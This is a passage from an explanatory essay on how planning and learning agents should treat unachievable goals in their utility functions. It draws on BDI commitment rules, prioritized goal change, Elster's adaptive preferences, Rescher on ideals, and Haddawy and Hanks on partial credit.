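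No finite run of failures would change this, because the formula gives a positive result for every n. Likewise, an agent that ranks its main goal first and follows the principle of regularity gives up only if the goal is a contradiction. A designer can make the agent give up in other cases by rounding very small probabilities down to zero, but the choice of where to round depends on what the side task is worth.

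### Explicit rules for dropping a goal

Another approach is to build the conditions for giving up a goal into the agent's design. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarize two of Cohen and Levesque's types of commitment. A fanatically committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when another specified condition holds, such as the person who asked for it no longer wanting it.

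"BDI" stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. In Rao and Georgeff's theory, an agent may desire things that it believes to be unachievable, but it can adopt something as a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. An intention is a goal that the agent has committed itself to pursuing. They distinguish three strategies:

| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has succeeded |
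| Single-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Blind commitment works badly with unachievable goals. Rao and Georgeff prove that if a blindly committed agent does not procrastinate, meaning that each of its intentions ends at some point, it will eventually believe that it has succeeded. If the goal is unachievable, that belief must be false.

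Rao and Georgeff say that Cohen and Levesque's fanatical commitment corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are always true, but the two rules differ when the agent is unsure. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes something only if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. If the agent is unsure whether the landing place still stands, at least one of those worlds has no landing place, so the agent does not believe that it can cross, and the single-minded rule makes it give up. It does not believe that it cannot cross either, so a fanatical agent carries on. The single-minded agent therefore gives up as soon as q falls below 1, and the fanatical agent only when q reaches zero.

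Neither is a sensible rule for an agent that is always a little unsure, so a programmer would probably treat a sufficiently high probability as belief, which amounts to a cutoff for q. The threshold of 0.01 in the earlier example is also a cutoff, but it depends on the values of the two tasks. With a fixed cutoff of 0.05, the agent would abandon the main goal at q = 0.03, although trying it is worth 3 and the side task only 1. If the side task were worth 10, the agent would persist at q = 0.06, although trying the main goal is worth only 6. But the agent can follow a fixed rule without putting a value on every alternative.

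*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) combines a rule of this kind with strictly ranked goals. The agent goes down the list and activates each goal that is compatible with what it knows and with the active goals above it. It keeps the other goals but makes them inactive. In the paper's example, the agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order, and knows that a PhD is incompatible with both other goals. It therefore pursues wealth and happiness. If it learned that it could never be rich, the PhD would become active and happiness inactive.

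Because inactive goals stay on the list, the agent can resume one when circumstances change, without anyone having to restore it. But the agent switches to a lower goal only if it knows the higher one is impossible. As long as it considers some way of becoming rich possible, however unlikely, wealth stays active and keeps the agent from pursuing the PhD. The theory has no probabilities for weighing the two goals against each other, so it shares the main weakness of ranking one goal first.

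### Choosing among many goals

A learning agent that explores on its own may have thousands of possible goals, many of them unreachable. *SUN* scores each goal by multiplying its reachability by its novelty. Reachability is the average of γ^k, the discounted value of arriving at the goal k steps after leaving the agent's current position. Novelty is 1 divided by the number of earlier visits to the goal. This score has the same form as the calculation for the main goal and the side task, with novelty as the value of success and zero as the value of failure.

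One of the paper's examples has two rooms with no connection between them. The agent starts each run in one of the rooms at random, but rarely in the second. Suppose it is now in the first room, γ is 0.99, and it is considering three tiles:

| Tile | Earlier visits | Reachability | Novelty | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it stands | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| Ten steps away | 50 | 0.904 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.924 |
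| In the second room | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that ranks goals by novelty alone picks the tile in the second room, which it has rarely visited because the tile is hard to reach. If it ranks them by reachability alone, or by the sum of the two numbers, it picks the tile where it already stands. It picks the tile ten steps away only when it multiplies the two numbers. A designer could weight novelty differently in the sum, but would have to adjust the weight as the visits added up. Multiplying also rules out any goal whose reachability is zero, however novel it is.

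In practice, the agent has to learn how reachable each goal is, and its estimates are rarely exactly zero. If it mistakenly gave the tile in the second room a reachability of 0.02, that tile would score 0.02 and the agent would choose it. *SUN* therefore adds a rule for dropping goals. The agent records a goal's estimated reachability when it selects the goal, and if the estimate later falls below that level, it chooses again from a new set of candidates. With exact estimates and no chance events, reachability could only rise as the agent approached the goal, so a fall is a sign that something has gone wrong. Unlike the commitment rules, this rule lets the agent drop a goal before it believes the goal is unachievable. Ordinary bad luck can also trigger the rule, but that does little harm because the agent may choose the same goal again.

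The tests included a grid of four rooms, one of which the agent could enter by accident but not leave. Agents that kept one goal for a whole run did badly there because their goal could become unreachable on the way. Agents that compared goals at every step avoided this problem but switched goals throughout training. Agents that used the rule based on falling estimates gradually stopped switching as they learned to reach the goals they chose.

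In this grid and another with unconnected rooms, the researchers knew exactly which goals were reachable. Agents that used the product chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as agents that used novelty alone, and did so mainly early in training. In the same test, AdaGoal, an earlier method that selects the goals on which several learned estimates disagree most, kept choosing unreachable goals throughout training. *SUN*'s explanation is that the estimates disagree about such a goal until enough attempts have failed for all of them to show that it is unreachable, and each of those attempts uses up a run without producing new data.

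## Whether the utility function still measures usefulness

In the example with two unconnected rooms, the tile in the second room has the full novelty of 1 but scores zero, only because the agent cannot reach it. Setting its novelty to zero would give the same score and the same choice, at least until someone opened a door between the rooms. Whether a designer should care about the difference depends on what the novelty value is used for.

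### Two jobs for a utility function

On one view, a utility function only represents choices. Vartiainen, in the University of Helsinki lecture notes *Choice theory*, teaches that we can observe only an agent's behavior, not its utility, even in principle. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fits this view because it constructs utilities from preferences. Roy (2012), in a review of Itzhak Gilboa's *Rational Choice*, reports that Gilboa also explains utility through the coherence of choices. If two functions always lead to the same choices, neither is more correct, and the designer can use whichever is easier to compute.

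On the other view, the number should measure how much good an outcome does. One reason is that matching behavior is too easy. Grace (2021) describes an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that starts by observing that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground maximizes a function that returns 1 if the creature twitches exactly as it does. This function fits the behavior perfectly but doesn't explain what the twitching is good for. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, accepts the argument as sound but holds that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherent choices and goal-directed behavior.

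A designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has made any choices for it to represent, so the numbers must come from a judgment about what the outcomes are worth.

That judgment may be impossible to make on a single scale. McConnell (1989), in *Review of Ethical Idealism*, describes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's case against treating rationality as utility maximization. A car can be fast, safe, economical and reliable, and Rescher sees no common unit for these merits. Utility is a measure of value, so if value can't be measured, utility measures nothing. This is a serious problem for the measurement view, but a designer whose agent has to choose between cars still needs a way to weigh speed against safety.

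The two views are closer than they look, because an agent must also choose correctly in situations it has not met yet. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) presents the standard model, in which a person has one preference relation over a set X of alternatives. A choice problem is any nonempty subset of X, from which the person picks the best alternative. The same ranking must work for every subset. A coding that gives the right choices only while some outcome is out of reach therefore fails even as a representation of choices, unless that outcome will stay out of reach.

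### The impossible cure

"Zero utility" can mean that failure is worth zero, or that the designer has removed the goal from the utility function, so that success is worth zero too. Removing an impossible goal can still change how the agent responds to the impossibility.

Suppose that a cure for a disease is worth 100, that going without it is worth 0, and that nobody can currently make it. Research costing 5 has a 0.1 chance of making the cure available free. For an agent that still values the cure at 100, the research has an expected utility of

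0.1·100 + 0.9·0 − 5 = 5.

For an agent that has set the cure's value to zero, it is

0.1·0 + 0.9·0 − 5 = −5.

Only the agent that kept the cure's utility funds the research. Before anyone proposed the research, the two agents would have made the same choices, because nothing either of them could do would have led to the cure. They also agree on the facts, including the 0.1 chance that the research will work. The agent that set the cure's utility to zero would refuse to fund the research even if it were certain to work.

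Even if the designer plans to restore the value of 100 once the cure becomes possible, an agent that judges the research by its present utility function still values it at −5. If the agent instead uses the function it expects to have later, it pays for the research, but it may also gain a reason to make goals impossible. Suppose the designer assigns 0 to a cured population and −100 to an uncured one, but sets both to 0 whenever a cure is impossible. An agent with an even chance of finding a cure then has an expected utility of −50. It can raise this to 0 by destroying the only laboratory that could make the cure.

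Striking off an unachievable goal wrongly mixes feasibility into value. Current medicine cannot provide the cure, but research can change that, and the cure's worth to patients does not depend on whether it is possible. Haddawy and Hanks made the same distinction when they kept the muddy road out of the preference for a clean truck.

Putting an infinite price on the attempt keeps the two separate. No finite amount of money buys the cure now, so its price is infinite. If the research succeeds, the price falls to zero. Since the agent can always decline to buy, the opportunity is worth 100 minus the price, or 0 if the price is above 100. It is therefore worth 0 now and 100 after a success, so the research is again worth 0.1·100 − 5 = 5. The route planner that recorded the far bank as infinitely far away worked the same way, and only the distance had to be changed when someone found the ford.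 If successful research reduced the price only to 60, the opportunity would be worth 40 and the research 0.1·40 − 5 = −1, so the agent would rightly refuse to do the research.

The infinite price is harmless here because the agent learns the price before deciding whether to buy. If it had to commit before knowing whether the research had worked, it would average an infinite price with a price of zero. The result would be infinite, so the agent would refuse even if the chance of success were 0.999. An infinite price is therefore suitable when the agent will know, at the time it acts, that the goal is impossible. Uncertainty about whether an attempt will work should be represented in the probabilities.

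An infinite cost for failure is different, although both put an infinity into the calculation. The cost applies whenever the agent goes without the cure, an outcome it cannot decline. The research fails nine times in ten, so paying for it has an infinite expected cost, and so does doing nothing.

| What the designer records | Utility of research | Utility of doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
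| Cure worth 100, infinite price for now | 5 | 0 | Research |
| Cure worth 0 | −5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Infinite cost for going without the cure | −∞ | −∞ | No preference |

Assigning infinite cost to failure also misrepresents the value of the cure, which is 100. If the research were certain to succeed, the agent would do it even at a cost of a million.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and walks away saying that they are sour. Vartiainen uses the story as an example of what rationality rules out. According to Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, the fox changed its estimate of the grapes' utility when it should have changed only its estimate of the probability of reaching them. The same description fits giving a goal zero utility because it is unachievable. Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, which makes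 sense only if the agent judges them independently.

The philosopher Jon Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to what is possible. In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) asks what such preferences mean for utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian sees no loss in denying it the grapes. But the fox thinks so only because it expects to go without them, so its opinion can hardly justify that outcome. The same circular reasoning can arise with the cure. A funder who saw that the cure's value was zero would conclude that the research was pointless, although the value is zero only because nobody has done the research.

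Elster also argues that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied with whatever anyone did, so aiming to satisfy their preferences would give no guidance. Removing all of an agent's unachievable goals has a similar effect, because the agent can then never fall short of what it values, however little it can do.

The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* points out that the fox in the fable makes a factual mistake, since the grapes are not sour. A fox that stopped wanting them, or came to want not to eat them, would make no mistake. Losing the desire is the closest match to setting the cure's value to zero. A fox that believed the grapes were sour would change its mind if it tasted a fallen one, but a fox that had lost the desire would have no reason to taste it, and no new fact would make it want the grapes.

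Adapting one's desires isn't always a failing, though. According to the preface, Stoics and Buddhists who deliberately adapt their desires to the world seem to be planning their characters rationally, whereas the fox acts on a blind drive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this drive as a non-conscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Relief from that pain benefits a person and could be worth more than a small chance of getting the grapes, but a planning program that feels no such pain gains nothing comparable.

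Even for a person, the relief has a drawback. Elster opens the chapter with the prayer that asks for serenity to accept what one cannot change, courage to change what one can, and wisdom to know the difference. Finding out whether a goal is achievable often takes effort, as the research does, and someone who no longer values the goal has no reason to make that effort.

There is evidence that people mix value with likelihood. Fioretti describes experiments in which people prefer one bet when they choose between two, but ask a higher selling price for the other. They concentrate on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints* gives a formal model in which people adjust the weight they give each goal as their ability to attain it changes. If two goals are close enough substitutes, people give no weight to the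 one that is harder to attain.

Fioretti thinks that such behavior may be sensible as well as common. He quotes the mathematician Glenn Shafer's argument that adopting a goal ties value to belief because "goals are more attractive when they are feasible." For Fioretti, separating utility from probability works for a gambler who knows the rules of the game, but not for a firm or a government that is still working out its possibilities. This is a fair description of how people come to adopt goals, but it doesn't follow that they should forget what the rejected goals were worth. In the model of adapting tastes, dropping the harder goal does little harm while the easier substitute is available, but if the substitute disappears, the person has no reason to return to the harder goal.

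### Saving effort

The best practical argument for dropping hopeless goals is that it saves work. An agent with thousands of goals cannot reconsider all of them before every action. Wellman and Doyle value goals largely because goals reduce this kind of work. A goal narrows the search for a plan and gives the planner a simple test for when to stop, while full utility maximization seems to need far more computation.

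An agent can stop planning for a goal without changing what the goal is worth. Khan and Lespérance's framework did this by making goals inactive while keeping them on its list of goals. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, a survey of planning under uncertainty by Koenig, Muise and Sanner, mentions research on planners that can produce a certificate of when and why a problem has no solution. An agent could store this reason with the goal and return to the goal only if the reason no longer held.

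An agent needs to know a goal's value even to decide whether to ignore it. Suppose an impossible goal is worth 100, has a 0.0001 chance each day of becoming possible, and then stays possible. If each check reduces utility by 0.05, checking daily isn't worthwhile, because the expected gain is only 0.01 per check. After 30 days, the chance that the goal has become possible is about 0.003, so a check has an expected gain of 0.3 and is worthwhile. If the goal's value were set to zero, no check would ever be worthwhile.

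Assigning zero utility to an unachievable goal is safe if the goal can never become achievable. Nobody will ever construct a square with the area of a given circle using only a straightedge and compass, so an agent loses nothing by giving that outcome a value of zero. The same is true of a program that solves one fixed problem and then stops. An agent that can change what is possible, or that will still be running after someone else has changed it, can save effort by leaving the goal out of its search without changing its utility function.

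### Pursuing the unattainable

Even if an unachievable goal keeps a value of 100, it adds nothing to expected utility, because that value is multiplied by a probability of zero. Rescher nevertheless argues in *Ethical Idealism* (1987), as McConnell reports, that it can be rational to pursue a goal one knows to be unattainable, and he gives two reasons.

Pursuing an unachievable goal may serve other goals that are attainable. In Rescher's example, a commander tries to win a battle he knows is hopeless because the attempt will impress his superiors. McConnell replies that the commander is then pursuing his superiors' good opinion, and perhaps only wants to look as if he is trying to win. Expected utility explains the decision without settling which goal is the commander's real one. If victory has probability zero, the expected utility of fighting is the value of impressing his superiors minus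 the losses, regardless of how much he values victory.

Rescher answers that pursuing a goal with a minuscule chance of success is, in practice, no different from pursuing one with no chance. McConnell doubts this, and who is right depends on how the agent values failure. If victory is worth 100 and defeat zero, a one-in-a-million chance of winning adds only 0.0001 to expected utility, which could hardly matter. But if victory takes strict priority over everything else, the difference between that chance and no chance decides the choice, as it did for the main goal and the side task.

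Rescher's other reason is that aiming at the impossible can improve what one achieves. A police chief who tries to abolish corruption may remove 90% of it, which a lower aim could not have achieved. Suppose aiming for 90% would remove only 80%. A chief who values each percentage point equally should then aim for complete abolition, knowing it will not happen. The aim is a means to a better outcome, and the utility function measures that outcome. In *The Uneasy Union of Ideality and Pragmatism in Inquiry*, Rescher (2008) argues similarly that ideals in general can be of great practical benefit as guides, although by their nature nobody can realize them.

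This argument works only if getting closer to the goal has value. If the chief's utility were 1 for complete abolition and 0 for anything less, removing 90% and removing 80% would both be worth zero, and the chief would have no reason to choose the higher aim. The same is true if every result short of complete abolition has infinite cost, so both ways of representing failure remove the benefit Rescher has in mind.

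Others deny that an unattainable aim can be an ideal. In *Can What is Impossible to Achieve be an Ideal for Us?*, Vallicella considers a runner who would like to take two hours off his marathon time. Because the runner can't do it, Vallicella does not count it as an ideal for him, though it may be one for somebody else. This claim is about what a person should adopt as an aim, so it is consistent with the faster time being better and having a higher utility.

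*Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* defends ideals against the philosopher Larry Laudan, who rejected utopian aims for science. It argues that nobody can satisfactorily specify in advance how close to an ideal is close enough. A designer who has to assign a value to each partial success faces the same difficulty. The paper also argues that a lifelong struggle for a valuable ideal can bring lasting self-respect, at least to people of a certain temperament. An expected-utility agent could count that self-respect as a separate benefit of trying, like the good opinion of the commander's superiors.

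Rescher himself warns against pursuing one ideal at the expense of all others. A perfectly safe car with a top speed of 1.75 miles per hour would be a foolish design.

### Goals other things being equal

The police chief's problem comes from treating a goal as all or nothing. Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal is weaker, because it compares only outcomes that are otherwise the same. In their example, a hungry monkey wants bananas, and having them is better than not having them, other things being equal. But outcomes with bananas also differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many without.

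A goal in this sense gives only a direction of improvement. Both simple ways of coding failure add assumptions that the goal does not contain. Giving every failure a utility of zero makes all failures equally bad, including one in which the monkey is hurt. Giving every failure an infinite cost makes any finite-cost outcome with bananas better than any outcome without them.

The definition also helps a designer identify which value to keep when a goal becomes unachievable. Wellman and Doyle consider someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when it rains and not to wear one otherwise. Wearing a raincoat is not a goal in its own right, because its value depends on the weather. A deeper description of the preference is "I am dry." If the person has no raincoat, a designer can drop wearing one without loss, as long as being dry keeps its value. The agent would still have a reason to buy a coat or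 use an umbrella. The cure's value of 100, by contrast, stood for the benefit itself, and no other term in the utility function represented the patients' health.

Wellman and Doyle's goals can't guide every choice on their own. One outcome ranks above another only if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two are otherwise the same. The goals don't specify which of two competing goals matters more, and they contain no probabilities, so the designer still needs numbers for both.

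### Credit for coming close

Haddawy and Hanks supply such numbers for partial success. In one of their examples, an agent should put block B on a red block by noon, but getting B onto any block matters more than the block's color. They assign a utility of 1 if B is on a red block, 0.7 if it is on a block of another color, and 0 if it isn't on a block.

Suppose the agent can either search for a red block or settle for a blue block nearby. The search succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise takes until noon, while settling for the blue block is certain to work.

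| Situation | Action | All or nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red block may be in reach | Search | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Settle | 0 | 0.7 |
| There is no red block | Search | 0 | 0 |
| | Settle | 0 | 0.7 |

An agent that counts only complete success searches for a red block if there may be one, and has no preference if there is none. An agent that gives partial credit for a blue block settles for one in both cases, so it still does something useful when the full goal is unachievable.

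The value of 0.7 needs as much justification as a failure penalty. It means the agent should search only if the chance of finding a red block is above 0.7. If the designer had chosen 0.3, the agent would have searched in the example. Partial credit is also wrong for some goals. Haddawy and Hanks describe a truck that must be both loaded and fueled by 7 a.m., where doing only one is worth nothing. They treat the pair as a single goal, because adding separate credits for loading and fueling would reward an agent for preparing a truck that can't leave.

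Time can be a matter of degree too. Another example concerns delivering four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse. A delivery in the first minute after the earliest useful time has the highest weight, 40/820, and the weight falls steadily to 1/820 in the fortieth minute, after which deliveries are worth nothing. The utility of a delivery is its weight multiplied by ten times the number of tons. Haddawy and Hanks compare two plans, both of which deliver only two tons:

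- The first plan has an even chance of delivering both tons in the first minute or one ton in each of the first two minutes. Its expected utility is about 0.970.
- The second plan delivers both tons in the first minute with probability 0.4 and both in the second minute with probability 0.6. Its expected utility is about 0.961.

The first plan is slightly better because more of its tomatoes are likely to arrive in the first minute. (On this scale, all four tons arriving in the first minute would score about 1.95.) An agent that counted only the full four tons would give both plans zero utility, and one that gave failure an infinite cost couldn't choose between them either.

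Planning with utility functions of this kind takes more work than planning for a simple goal. Haddawy and Hanks limit the extra work by keeping each goal as a separate term in the function. A planner can then calculate upper and lower limits on the utility of an unfinished plan, and discard the plan if its upper limit is below another plan's lower limit.

### The planners' own criticism

All-or-nothing goals have been the usual choice in planning research. Haddawy and Hanks looked at three 1990s AI planning conferences and found 67 papers that described a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of these, any plan that achieved the goal counted as successful, with no distinction between successful plans.

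Twenty years later, Koenig and colleagues made a similar complaint about planning under uncertainty. Researchers had mostly concentrated on reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost, while many realistic problems need a more complex objective. They attribute this partly to the efficient methods available for simple objectives. If an agent minimizes expected total cost, its best action depends only on its current state. Among nonlinear utility functions, only exponential ones such as g^C keep this property. With any other, the planner also has to track the cost so far, as it did with the goal bonus. Koenig and colleagues add that planners often discount costs purely for mathematical convenience.

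The popularity of a coding is therefore weak evidence that it measures what people care about. Koenig and colleagues give several cases where expected cost doesn't measure this. In a one-time, high-stakes decision, such as how to respond to an oil spill, most people worry more about the worst case than the average. A lunar rover may have to reach a target before it runs out of energy, which calls for a utility of 1 within the energy limit and 0 beyond it. Or the rover may have no particular target and need to collect as much scientific data as its energy allows, so there is no single point at which it succeeds or fails.

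Some tasks never end. Koenig and colleagues describe an agent that must keep returning to its charging station for as long as it operates. If each trip has a cost, the agent's total cost grows without limit even though it never fails. They cite a 2011 method that instead minimizes the expected cost between one success and the next, which can stay finite.
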